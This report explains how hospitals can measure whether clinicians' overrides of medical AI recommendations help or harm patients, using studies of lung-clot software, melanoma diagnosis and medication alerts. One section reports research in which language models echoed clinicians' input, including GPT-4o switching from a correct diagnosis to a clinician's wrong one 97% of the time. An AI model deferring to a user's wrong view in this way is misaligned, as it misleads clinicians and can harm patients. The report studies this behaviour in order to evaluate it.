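# Measuring whether clinicians' overrides of AI help or harm patients

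## What an override is and when it helps

Hospitals increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that propose a diagnosis, a treatment or a warning for an individual patient. Clinicians usually make the final decision and can override the system. The European Union's AI Act requires that a human overseer of a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (quoted in Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*). This power protects patients from the system's mistakes, but it also lets a clinician dismiss a correct warning. A hospital that wants to treat overrides as a matter of patient safety has to find out which happens more often, and with what consequences for patients.

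Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lungs, and order a CT scan. Software flags a clot on the scan. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a health system where such a flag sends the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, with an orange alert and a heat map over the suspicious spot. The radiologist opens the alert, examines the spot, decides it is an artefact and reports a clear scan. The patient goes home without blood thinners.

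The flag is a *recommendation*, meaning anything the AI proposes for one patient, such as a diagnosis, an alert, a risk category or a treatment. The radiologist's judgement differs from it, so the case is a *disagreement*. It is also an *override*, because she saw the flag and her final report departs from it. Many disagreements never become overrides. For example, a junior doctor may doubt an alert but comply anyway. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) ran a clot detector over scans that radiologists had already reported. None of the resulting disagreements was an override, because the radiologists had never seen the output. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that clinicians have seen.

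### The forms an override takes

The radiologist looked at the evidence and rejected the alert. Another radiologist might never open the alert and report the same scan as clear. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call the first "active vetting" and the second "passive bypass". The patient goes home untreated either way, but an unopened alert provides no evidence about clinical judgement, and strictly it should not count towards the override rate. A hospital that pools the two will blame its radiologists' judgement for what may be a problem with how alerts appear on screen.

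Overrides can be hard to tell apart from acceptances. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied drug warnings in a Seoul emergency department. The warnings came from fixed rules, not a learning system, and appeared as a line of text that the doctor could ignore without clicking anything. The log listed 182 of the 382 sampled warnings as accepted. Reviewers then read the patients' records and found that many doctors had dropped the order when the warning appeared, then placed the same order again within 48 hours. Counting those cases, the reviewers classed 355 of the 382 responses as overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances were actually overrides.

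Clinicians also follow recommendations in part. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians work through real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with an AI that recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs to raise blood pressure. Half of the clinicians did what the researchers called negotiating. They accepted one treatment but not the other, changed the dose, or agreed with the plan but delayed part of it for a few hours. The clinicians' decisions matched the AI's recommendations for both treatments about 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they could not see them, but this measure leaves out partial agreement.

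It is not settled whether partly following an AI's recommendation counts as an override. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small lung clot and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor leans towards none but eventually prescribes a short course. In their view, the doctor has not overruled the system, because its output influenced her decision. Under a definition based on the final decision, she has, because the patient did not get what the AI recommended. A hospital can use either definition, provided that it records partial adoption separately and uses the same definition in every department.

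The risk of an override also depends on its direction. A radiologist who dismisses a positive flag risks missing a clot, while one who reports a clot on a scan that the AI passed as clear risks having a healthy patient treated with drugs that cause bleeding. The second kind of override is also harder to count. In the system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe, a negative result appears as a grey indicator with no alert, so it is less certain that the radiologist noticed it.

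Overrides that look identical on screen can have different causes. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that runs an AI recommendation system, list five in *Learning from Disagreement*. The clinician may know something that is missing from the record, may read the same facts differently, may lack the time, may be bound by a clinic protocol, or may lack the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. Their example of the last is a nurse practitioner who accepts the evidence for a heart-failure drug but has never started a patient on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. His override does not mean he thinks the recommendation is wrong. Clinicians do not label their overrides by cause, however, and Singh and colleagues concede that the cause has to be inferred from patterns in the data.

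### Four possible results

An override helps or harms depending on what it replaced. When a case has a right answer, the AI is either right or wrong and the clinician either follows or overrides it, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on pricing used cars, uses a standard set of names for these outcomes, which are correct adherence (following right advice), detrimental adherence (following wrong advice), corrective override (overriding wrong advice) and detrimental override (overriding right advice). The wider literature on human-AI decisions, reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting right advice.

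*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives figures from an experiment in which 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed each lesion unaided and later again with an AI's advice and explanation. The 1,508 diagnoses are regrouped below by the AI's advice and the clinician's final decision.

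| | Clinician follows | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct adherence: 994 | Detrimental override: 218 |
| **AI wrong** | Shared error: 195 | Corrective override: 101 |

The clinicians overrode the AI 319 times, an override rate of 21%, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

The lower-left cell shows *shared errors*, in which the clinician and the AI agree and are both wrong. Counting disagreements misses them. In 64 of the 195 shared errors, the clinician had been right without the AI and switched to its wrong answer. This is consistent with *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In the other 131, the clinician had made the same mistake without the AI.

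Shared errors of that second sort can occur without any influence from the AI. In a randomised simulation of primary-care consultations, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they saw it, and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden from them. They made the error more often when they saw the suggestion, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 19 consultations matter more here, because in those the case misled both the physician and the software independently.

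Studies of AI accuracy often leave this cell empty by design. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products that detect bleeding in the brain. Two radiologists and all three products had called 3,517 of the 3,902 head scans clear, and the researchers counted these as truly clear without looking at the images again. This saves work and is reasonable when the aim is to rank products, but any bleed that both radiologists and all three products missed is counted as a correct result.

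### Equal rates, opposite results

Suppose that two hospitals, North and South, each put 1,000 recommendations in front of their clinicians, who override 100. Suppose also that every case has two possible answers, so that an override either corrects an AI error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. At North, 40 overrides correct the AI and 60 spoil a right answer. At South the split is 70 and 30. Both hospitals report an override rate of 10%. Yet North ends up with 20 more wrong answers than it would have had by following the AI every time, and South with 40 fewer. (The 900 recommendations that each hospital followed may contain no shared errors or a hundred. The figures are silent on that.)

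Published override rates also don't show how many overrides were justified. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Depending on the study, reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides clinically justified. If a hospital knows only that its doctors override 80% of alerts, its share of justified overrides could be anywhere in that second range.

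Counting errors is not enough either, because some errors harm patients more than others. Suppose all of North's overrides go against a negative AI result. In 40 cases the radiologist finds a clot that the AI missed, and in 60 she reports a clot that is not there. Suppose all of South's overrides go against a positive result, and 70 dismiss false alarms while 30 dismiss real clots. Suppose also that a missed clot is five times as bad as a false alarm.

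| | Overrides that correct the AI | Overrides that spoil a right answer | Net result, all errors equal | Net result, missed clot counts five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 40 missed clots found | 60 false alarms raised | 20 worse | 140 better |
| **South** | 70 false alarms dismissed | 30 real clots dismissed | 40 better | 80 worse |

North now gains 40 × 5 = 200 and loses 60, for a net of +140, while South gains 70 and loses 30 × 5 = 150, for a net of −80. Both signs have flipped, and a weight lower than five would also do this. North's net becomes positive once a missed clot counts more than 1.5 false alarms, and South's becomes negative at about 2.3.

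The right weight is partly a medical question. Pulmonary embolism kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment, according to figures that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, so missing 100 clots leads to at least 20 additional deaths on average. A weight of five would then imply that treating 100 patients needlessly does as much harm as four deaths. But Pozzi and colleagues point out that very small clots may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily, and for such a patient the weight could fall below one.

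That case also shows a limit of the four-way table. The AI can be right that a clot exists, yet its recommendation to treat can leave the patient worse off. Treatment decisions often have no known correct answer, and Sivaraman and colleagues chose sepsis partly because nobody can know the best decision at the time. For such decisions, the comparison has to be based on patient outcomes.

### The override effect

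Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, supply a convenient notation. Let Y be a harm, such as death within 30 days, scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Write Y(d) for the outcome that a patient would have under decision d. Each patient has one such outcome for every decision the clinician could have taken. If D is the clinician's final decision and A the AI's recommendation, then

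**override effect = average of Y(D) − Y(A), taken over the overridden cases.**

Because Y is a harm, a positive number means that overriding hurt patients and a negative number means that it helped them. If the harm is a wrong answer and all errors count equally, North's override effect is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 and South's is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. The formula works without a judgment about who was right, and it also works for partial adoption. For the patient on the short course, D is the short course and A is the full dose.

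A hospital observes only Y(D). The radiologist overrode the flag and the patient went home, so the hospital can learn what happened to her without blood thinners, but not what would have happened with them. If she is well a month later, the scan may have been clear, or a small clot may have dissolved untreated. If she dies of a clot, treatment might have saved her, or it might have failed. The North and South examples included both terms, but no real hospital has the second one. To estimate it from patients whose doctors followed the AI, the hospital has to ask whether those patients were equally ill to begin with.

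An override often prevents anyone from collecting the evidence needed to judge it. If a doctor overrides a recommendation to test, for example, there is no test result. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem; in medicine, it could be called *selective outcomes*. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed their method for bail decisions, which have the same problem. A judge who demands cash bail never finds out whether the defendant would have behaved if released without it.

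### Accuracy, access and overruling

The override effect compares the clinician's final decision with the AI recommendation it replaced. It is easy to confuse with two other quantities. An AI's accuracy compares its recommendations with the truth and involves no clinician. The effect of access compares patients whose clinicians have the AI with patients whose clinicians do not. One of these three measures can be favorable while another is unfavorable, as in the melanoma figures.

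The AI in that experiment was right in 80.4% of the diagnoses. The clinicians were right in 66.2% unaided and in 72.6% with its advice, a gain of 96 correct diagnoses. They would have made another 117 correct diagnoses if they had followed the AI every time, so their overrides made them less accurate overall. Over 319 overrides, that is an override effect of +0.37. Someone who looked only at the gain from access might conclude that the clinicians had chosen well when to override the AI.

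The pattern reverses among the 15 best performers. Their overrides corrected 15 answers and spoiled 14, but their correct diagnoses fell from 179 out of 205 without the AI to 167 with it, mostly because they accepted wrong advice. These numbers are small, and Wies and colleagues probably picked the group on its unaided scores, in which case some decline was to be expected anyway. Still, a hospital that tracked only this group's overrides would not have noticed a problem.

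Decisions made by clinicians with an AI differ from those of the AI alone only when the clinician overrides it. The difference in average harm between the two therefore equals the override rate multiplied by the override effect. In the melanoma experiment, that is 0.21 × 0.37, or just under 8 percentage points, which is the difference between 72.6% and 80.4%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge making bail decisions saw a risk score and a resulting recommendation in some cases and not in others. Seeing them did not measurably change the judge's rate of misclassification. But the recommendations alone would have done significantly worse than the judge who saw them, both in predicting missed court dates and in predicting new violent crime. On those two measures, the judge's overrides were corrections on balance.

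## Records of deployed systems

A hospital that already uses an AI system can start with the system's logs, which cover every patient and record what clinicians do in routine care. But a log that holds only the AI's output and the clinician's final decision is not enough to judge whether an override helped or harmed the patient.

### What to record

Someone reviewing the radiologist's decision a year after she dismissed the clot flag has to know what the software flagged and when, what she thought before she saw the alert, what she reported and why, and what happened to the patient. The table lists these items and what Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had for each in their study of lung-clot software.

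| Entry | Why a reviewer needs it | In the lung-clot data? |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | There is no disagreement to count without it | Yes, for 86% of scans after the rollout |
| Software version | An update can change which scans the AI flags | Not listed |
| Time of the alert, and whether the clinician opened it | An unseen alert is not an override | Yes |
| Clinician's view before the alert | It shows whether the AI changed her mind | Only the time at which she began her draft |
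| Final decision | It settles whether she followed the AI | Yes, taken by software from the text of her report |
| Reason | Overrides that look the same can have different causes | Not listed |
| Later outcomes | They are the only evidence of help or harm | Yes, 58 kinds, including deaths and bleeding |

A clinician's view before she sees the AI's alert is easy to overlook. If a radiologist drafts a report of no clot, sees the alert and changes her mind, the final record is the same as if she had spotted the clot herself. The difference matters in this health system because alerts usually came late. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of them arrived after she had opened the scan, and she often began dictating at once. The reporting software could save her draft as it stood when the alert appeared, without taking any of her time. Clinicians' reasons for their decisions are harder to collect,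 because they take time to type and a doctor who expects lawyers to read them may not give the real ones.

A record should also include what the clinician did next. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British heart specialists how they would respond if an AI contradicted their diagnosis. Most often they said they would order more tests. Others said they would ask a colleague or review the patient's notes. A log with only the options "accepted" and "overridden" cannot record these responses, although an extra test may be the main consequence of the disagreement for the patient.

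### Which cases to count

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected 117,063 scans, read by 389 radiologists at eight sites between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the AI software at different times from August 2019 to July 2022, so nearly half the scans predate it, and about 9,000 later ones have no recorded AI output. That leaves 53,880 scans on which a radiologist and the AI could disagree. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

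| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI flags a clot** | about 4,810 | about 940 |
| **AI finds no clot** | about 850 | about 47,290 |

Radiologists and the AI disagreed on 3.3% of all scans. Radiologists rejected 16.3% of the AI's flags and reported a clot on 1.8% of the scans it had passed as clear. Of the clots that radiologists reported, 15% were on scans without a flag. A hospital could publish any of these figures as its disagreement rate.

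The study's headline figures, 84% agreement when the AI flags a clot and 97% when it does not, use yet another denominator, the number of radiologists. Each radiologist counts equally, however few scans they read. The 44 least busy read only 300 scans between them, but they count slightly more in the average than the 42 busiest, who read 41,241. Those 44 reported clots on 5.3% of the scans that the AI had cleared. This is why the radiologists' average rate of disagreement with a negative result is 2.8%, while the rate per scan is 1.8%.

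The gap between 84% and 97% is weak evidence for Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' view that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its flags. Radiologists went against the AI about as often in one direction (940 times) as in the other (850). The percentages differ so much because the AI clears more than eight scans for each one it flags. Radiologists who had never seen the AI's output could have produced the same gap.

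None of these figures is strictly an override rate, because the logs do not record which results the radiologists saw. The closest measure of this is whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the alert's image, which the median radiologist did for 32% of alerts. That measure is probably too strict, because a radiologist can notice an orange alert without hovering over it.

### Why rejections fell

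In the first year after the rollout, radiologists rejected about 30% of flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of negative results throughout.

This may be because radiologists learned over time that many of the flags they doubted were right. They probably had something to learn, since Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists in an experiment gave AI predictions too little weight. It may also be automation bias, with radiologists checking flags less carefully as they grew used to them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention both explanations, and add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to reduce their liability for missed clots.

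The rejection rate alone cannot establish whether overrides help or harm patients. Suppose, for example, that of every 100 flags, 85 mark real clots and 15 are false alarms.

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | Total rejected | Wrong final reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First year** | 17 | 13 | 30 | 19 |
| **Second year, learning** | 1 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| **Second year, automation bias** | 9 | 3 | 12 | 21 |

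The hospital's log contains only the "total rejected" column. In one case the radiologists make about 75% fewer errors than before, and in the other they make slightly more.

To tell the two apart, the hospital needs to know which flags were right. Experts could re-read a sample of flagged scans from both years without knowing what the radiologist had decided. The sample would have to include accepted flags, because automation bias leads radiologists to accept wrong ones. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss those errors. A lung-clot study at Northwell reviewed only disagreements, and its reviewers mostly sided with the radiologist, according to the trade news site DOTmed.

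Some clues are easier to get. If radiologists learn from their own cases, one who first uses the software in its third year should start out rejecting close to 30% of flags. A newcomer who starts at 12% has either picked up the department's habits or is using different software. Saved drafts would also help, because under automation bias more radiologists would abandon a correct draft after seeing a wrong flag.

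The AI's flags may also have changed while the radiologists' behavior stayed much the same. The AI flagged a clot on 10.7% of scans. If radiologists had accepted 18 more of every 100 flags and nothing else had changed, the share of scans reported as showing a clot should have risen by about two percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in that share. Its monthly swings between 7% and 14% could hide such a rise, but fewer false alarms from the software would also explain why radiologists accepted a larger share of flags without reporting more clots. The researchers describe the software's core functions as consistent over the period, which counts against this explanation. Version numbers would have helped check whether the software had changed.

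### Differences between radiologists

Individual radiologists varied widely around this average. In the year of the rollout, the median radiologist rejected about 20% of flags, and one at the 95th percentile rejected about 65%. By the fifth year, the median rate had fallen to zero. The 95th percentile fell to 30% in the second year but was back at about 50% by the fifth.

A hospital should check how many flags a radiologist saw before questioning a 50% rejection rate, because a rate based on only a few flags can be high by chance. The less busy half of the 169 radiologists in the comparison read 1,920 scans between them, which at the average flag rate means two or three flags each over the whole period. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any flag and saw two flags in a year, about 71% would reject neither, 27% would reject one and 3% would reject both. The median rejection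 rate would be 0% and the 95th percentile 50%, the same as the study's figures for year five, even with no real difference between radiologists.

Busier radiologists' rates vary less by chance, so chance may not explain the whole spread. But even with 50 flags, a radiologist whose true rate is 16% could easily have an observed rate anywhere from 6% to 26%. The finding that women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0% also calls for caution, because it compares 45 women with 101 men and is barely statistically significant. Years of experience had no clear relation to how often radiologists rejected flags.

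Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they hovered over the alert's image. The least engaged group hovered over 8% of alerts and rejected 19% of flags. The third group hovered over 26% and rejected 9%, and the most engaged group hovered over 45% and rejected 19%. The distinction between passive bypass and active vetting is based on these results. The researchers suggest that moderate use may be a "sweet spot", in which radiologists use the tool for confirmation without scrutinising it too much.

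The data do not fully support that conclusion. High agreement is good only if the flags were right, and the study did not independently check whether they were. The study also compares radiologists rather than cases, and those who hover often may get more doubtful flags. A better test would compare each radiologist's rejections of flags she opened with her rejections of flags she did not open.

The engagement logs record a hover time of exactly one minute for every radiologist, which looks more like a software default than a measurement. They also contain an average of 702 notifications for each of 148 radiologists, or about 104,000 in all, although the AI flagged clots on only about 5,700 scans. The notifications must include something else, perhaps repeat alerts or flags for other conditions. Before using such logs to judge its staff, a hospital should find out what each entry means.

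### Second scans

A later scan might seem to settle who was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI output, and 1,375 of them (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. (A chart caption in the paper gives 84,640 patients and 4,095 returns, but 84,640 is the number of patients in the whole study, half of whom had their scans before the AI arrived.)

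When only the radiologist had reported a clot, both the radiologist and the AI found none on 54% of the second scans. The published percentages are consistent with 26 of 48 patients. This doesn't establish that the AI had been right in more than half of these cases, because the group is very small and more than 90% of the patients with this kind of disagreement did not return within the 30 days.

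There is also the medical objection that patients with a diagnosed clot normally get blood thinners, and clots go away. In *Correlation between anticoagulant initiation time and thrombolysis at 30 days* (Zhou, Yang and Liu, 2025), clots had cleared completely in 112 (54.6%) of 205 treated patients in Shanghai who had a repeat CT after 30 days. In *Feasibility of monitoring the resolution of acute pulmonary embolism*, which tracked clots with repeated MRI scans, 10% of the original clots remained after a month.

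So even if the radiologists had been right every time, about half of the second scans could still have come back clear. The match between 54% and 54.6% is partly luck, since the second scans in the American study could take place at any point in the 30 days, and patients who return are not typical. In the same study, when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of second scans. That is not proof that most of the agreed diagnoses were wrong. Checking a disputed diagnosis therefore requires looking at the first scan again.

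Rejected flags raise a different problem, because those patients had no diagnosed clot to treat. The percentages are consistent with 26 patients returning for a second scan, eight of whom (31%) now had a clot that both the radiologist and the AI found. Only about one in 20 patients with rejected flags returned, probably because they were still unwell, and some clots may have formed after the first scan, so the 31% can't be taken as the share of rejected flags in which radiologists had missed a clot. The other patients may have recovered, gone to another hospital or died. This is again the problem of selective outcomes, since doctors chose which patients to scan a second time.

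### Deaths

Mortality has the advantage of not depending on who orders another scan. The abstract of the January 2026 paper reports no change in mortality after the rollout. But in the paper's table of patients, 30-day mortality rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference more than five times its standard error. One-year mortality barely changed, from 11.7% to 11.8%.

The rise does not show that the AI harmed patients, because the later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments went up from 56% to 75%. These changes could also hide a benefit. A comparison of all patients before and after the rollout reflects access to the AI, not overrides alone.

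A separate version of the study's abstract addresses overrides more directly by reporting 30-day mortality for each combination of radiologist and AI findings. Compared with patients in whom neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot, mortality was 3.4 percentage points higher when both found one, 4.0 points higher when the radiologist rejected an AI flag, and 5.5 points higher when only the radiologist found a clot. These figures deserve less weight than the study's other results because the paper that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues posted in January 2026 doesn't include them or explain how the researchers calculated them.

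If they are correct, patients with rejected flags died 0.6 percentage points more often than patients with accepted flags. With only about 940 rejected flags, chance alone could shift that difference by about two points either way, so it is weak evidence that every 1,000 rejections caused six additional deaths.

The other problem is *confounding by severity*, which more data would not fix. Patients whose clinicians overrode the AI differ in how ill they were from patients whose clinicians followed it. For example, a clinician might reject a blood clot flag for a man with severe pneumonia and no clot, who then dies of the pneumonia, and accept one for a woman with a small clot who is otherwise healthy. Comparing their outcomes reveals little about what would have happened to the man on blood thinners.

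Mortality was highest in the group where only the radiologist found a clot, and the abstract offers three explanations. Radiologists may be catching serious clots that the AI misses, their diagnoses may lead to more aggressive treatment, or radiologists may be seeing clots that are not there in very sick patients. The figures don't show whether these overrides were valuable, as the first explanation implies, or mistakes, as the last does.

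### Where disagreements cluster

An overall rate can also hide where clinicians and the AI disagree most. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) examined chest X-rays of 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital, where radiologists used software that looks for 21 conditions. The abstract gives an average disagreement rate of 6.5%, but the table of findings gives 5.3%.

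Both figures are rates per finding per X-ray. They are low because most findings are rare, so the radiologist and the software usually agree that a given finding is absent. Adding up the rates for all 20 categories in the table gives an average of about one disagreement per patient. On 26.6% of X-rays, the radiologist and the software disagreed about whether there was anything to report.

The rates for individual findings range from almost zero to 15.4% for scars in the lung. The rate for a widened mediastinum, where the space between the lungs looks too broad, was 11.8%. The published error rates imply that the software marked this finding on about 13% of X-rays and that radiologists rejected about six out of seven of those marks. A hospital that saw this in its own logs would have good reason to examine that part of the software, even if the average rate looked fine.

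One radiologist labelled more than 99% of the X-rays in the study, so the pattern of disagreements may reflect that person's habits as much as the software's faults. Sanchez and colleagues treated the final reports as correct when they calculated the software's error rates, so every disagreement counted as an error by the software.

Disagreements also cluster in certain patients. Besides their survey, Mahdavi and colleagues analysed 854 patients from PROTEUS, a randomised trial of AI for stress echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart at rest and under strain). All the patients were in the arm in which clinicians received the AI's report.

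Clinicians and the AI agreed in 512 cases, which the study reports as 60%. This is the share of all cases in which the AI gave the clinician a matching second opinion. The total includes 222 scans that the AI rejected for poor image quality and seven other cases in which the clinician reached no conclusion. Among the 625 cases where both gave a clear answer, they agreed in 82%.

Even the 82% figure overstates how well the AI and clinicians agreed about disease, because 474 of the 512 agreements were on patients without signs of it. The AI rated 74 patients as high risk, and clinicians found nothing wrong in 36 of them. Both may have been right in some of these 36 disagreements, because the AI was estimating whether a coronary artery was at least 70% blocked, while the clinician was looking for heart muscle that moved abnormally under strain.

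Among the 625, the disagreement rate was 28% in patients with known coronary artery disease and 16% in the others. It was 26% in patients with diabetes and 16% in those without, and 22% in patients with high blood pressure and 14% in those without. Many patients have more than one of these conditions, so the comparisons cannot show which matters. Mahdavi and colleagues think the rates differ because the AI sees only images, while the clinician also knows the patient's history. Alternatively, these hearts may be harder to read, in which case both sides may make more mistakes. Patients with these conditions are also at higher risk of future heart trouble, so a hospital has more reason to track disagreements about them separately.

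### When the AI has seen the clinician's opinion

The systems described so far work from images and are not given the clinician's opinion. But a doctor who describes a case to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, may include her own opinion. If the model's answer then matches that opinion, it may only be repeating what she told it.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how clinicians' input affects language models' recommendations, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each case to eight models, in 21 configurations, and asked for a list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They then presented the same case with an expert's list and told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

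The models' answers still moved closer to the expert's. The share with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the equivalent share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Another test used one older model, GPT-4o, and opinions that real clinicians had written on a separate set of cases. In that test, the overlap in diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

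When the models saw the expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis, they included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone, though they may just have copied it. When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the expert's next steps with plausible bad ones, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. These models are no longer the newest, and a hospital would have to test whichever one it uses.

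In a further experiment, a simulated clinician challenged the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o switched every time when its diagnosis was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched 97% of the time when its diagnosis was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. It was therefore only 1.03 times as likely to switch when the clinician was right as when she was wrong, which makes it almost worthless as a second opinion. For GPT-5 with its reasoning mode on, the ratio was about four, but the model accepted only about 27% of correct challenges.

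The disagreement rate in a hospital's records could fall because the AI has become more likely to repeat what clinicians tell it. If a doctor types a wrong diagnosis and the model repeats it, the log counts an agreement even though both are wrong. The record should therefore include everything the clinician typed before the AI answered.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use easily swayed models get the model's answer before giving their own. This keeps the model's answer independent, but clinicians then read it before committing to an answer, which risks automation bias. To keep both answers independent, clinicians would have to write theirs down first and leave it out of the model's input. Doing this for every patient would be a lot of work, but a hospital could do it for a random sample of cases and use those to check how strongly agreement in the other cases suggests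 a correct answer.

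## Expert review of disagreements

A hospital's logs can show that a radiologist dismissed an AI's clot warning, but not whether she was right to. To find out, researchers usually ask other experts to review the scan or chart and decide whether the clinician or the AI was right, which is called *adjudication*. Hospitals reviewed overrides of prescribing alerts this way years before they adopted modern AI, and those reviews remain the longest record of overrides.

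### Medication alerts

Prescribing alerts warn doctors about problems with a drug order, such as a patient's allergy to the drug or a dose that is too high for someone with failing kidneys. Two of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed took place in the intensive-care units of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The later one, which ran from July 2016 to April 2017, shows the usual steps of expert review.

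Doctors had overridden 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. To choose cases, the researchers kept the kinds of alert that a pilot study had identified as frequent or dangerous. They excluded patients who left hospital within 24 hours of the override, because harm would have had little time to appear. This left 2,448 overrides.

A group of clinicians then wrote criteria for an *appropriate override* of each type of alert. One consideration was whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Another was the patient's QT interval, the time the heart takes to recover electrically after each beat. Some drugs lengthen this interval, and a very long one can set off a fatal heart rhythm.

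Two clinical pharmacists then independently applied the criteria to every override. They discussed the cases they disagreed on, and a physician helped with any they could not resolve. They judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate.

In the last step, two reviewers read summaries of what happened to each patient who received the drug and decided whether it had caused an injury. The summaries left out the pharmacists' verdict, since a reviewer who knows that an override was judged inappropriate may be quicker to blame the drug for a symptom such as confusion. The reviewers found 16.5 definite or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

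The study compares two kinds of override, so it does not show whether overriding an alert harms patients more than complying with it. Complying has risks too. Haloperidol, the drug behind the most interaction alerts, calms delirious patients, and a delirious patient who goes without it may pull out a breathing tube. The reviewers counted injuries from drugs that patients received, but not injuries from withholding drugs.

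Even between the two kinds of override, part of the difference in outcomes is due to confounding by severity. Of the 50 events that the reviewers classed as serious, 36 were long QT intervals, which they counted whenever the interval passed 500 milliseconds. The criteria for appropriateness also included the patient's QT interval before the drug. A patient who starts at 490 is therefore probably more likely both to have the override classed as inappropriate and to pass 500 whatever the doctor orders. The one patient with a life-threatening event, who died a few days after a cardiac arrest, had arrived at the hospital with an interval of 535.

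The rates also don't show how few events there were. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 of those led to an event, though 52 of these events were only "potential". The two published rates fit that total only if about 80 of the 1,636 overrides were inappropriate, which would mean that about 13 events followed inappropriate overrides and 43 followed appropriate ones. Stopping every inappropriate override would then still have left about three quarters of the events.

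The earlier Boston study covered 2009 to 2011. Both studies found that appropriateness depended heavily on the type of alert.

| Alert type | Overrides judged appropriate, 2009–2011 | Overrides judged appropriate, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 94% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 84% | 82.0% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 57% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 27% | 87.5% |
| Dose | not studied | 43.9% |

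The rate of appropriate overrides for kidney alerts more than tripled, but this is unlikely to be because doctors' judgement improved. In 2015 the hospital replaced its home-grown record system with a commercial one, which added alerts about potassium, magnesium and other electrolytes. These made up half of the overridden kidney alerts in the later study, and most were of no clinical importance, so doctors were right to ignore them. The rate therefore depends on the quality of the alerts as well as on doctors' judgement, and a hospital can raise it by adding useless alerts. The 14.3% for older patients is based on only 21 overrides, three of them appropriate, because doctors accepted nearly all of those alerts.

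### The Northwell lung-clot reviews

Reviewers can check whether a scan shows a clot by looking at it again, which is a narrower question than whether a prescription was wise. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey, 2024) describes such a review at Northwell Health, a New York system with 19 hospitals, which ran 32,501 lung scans through Aidoc's clot detector between September 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists had to record "clot" or "no clot" in a fixed field of the report. Language software compared that field with the report's text, and staff checked any mismatch by hand. Expert radiologists then reviewed every scan on which the report and the AI differed, and Northwell corrected the report where necessary.

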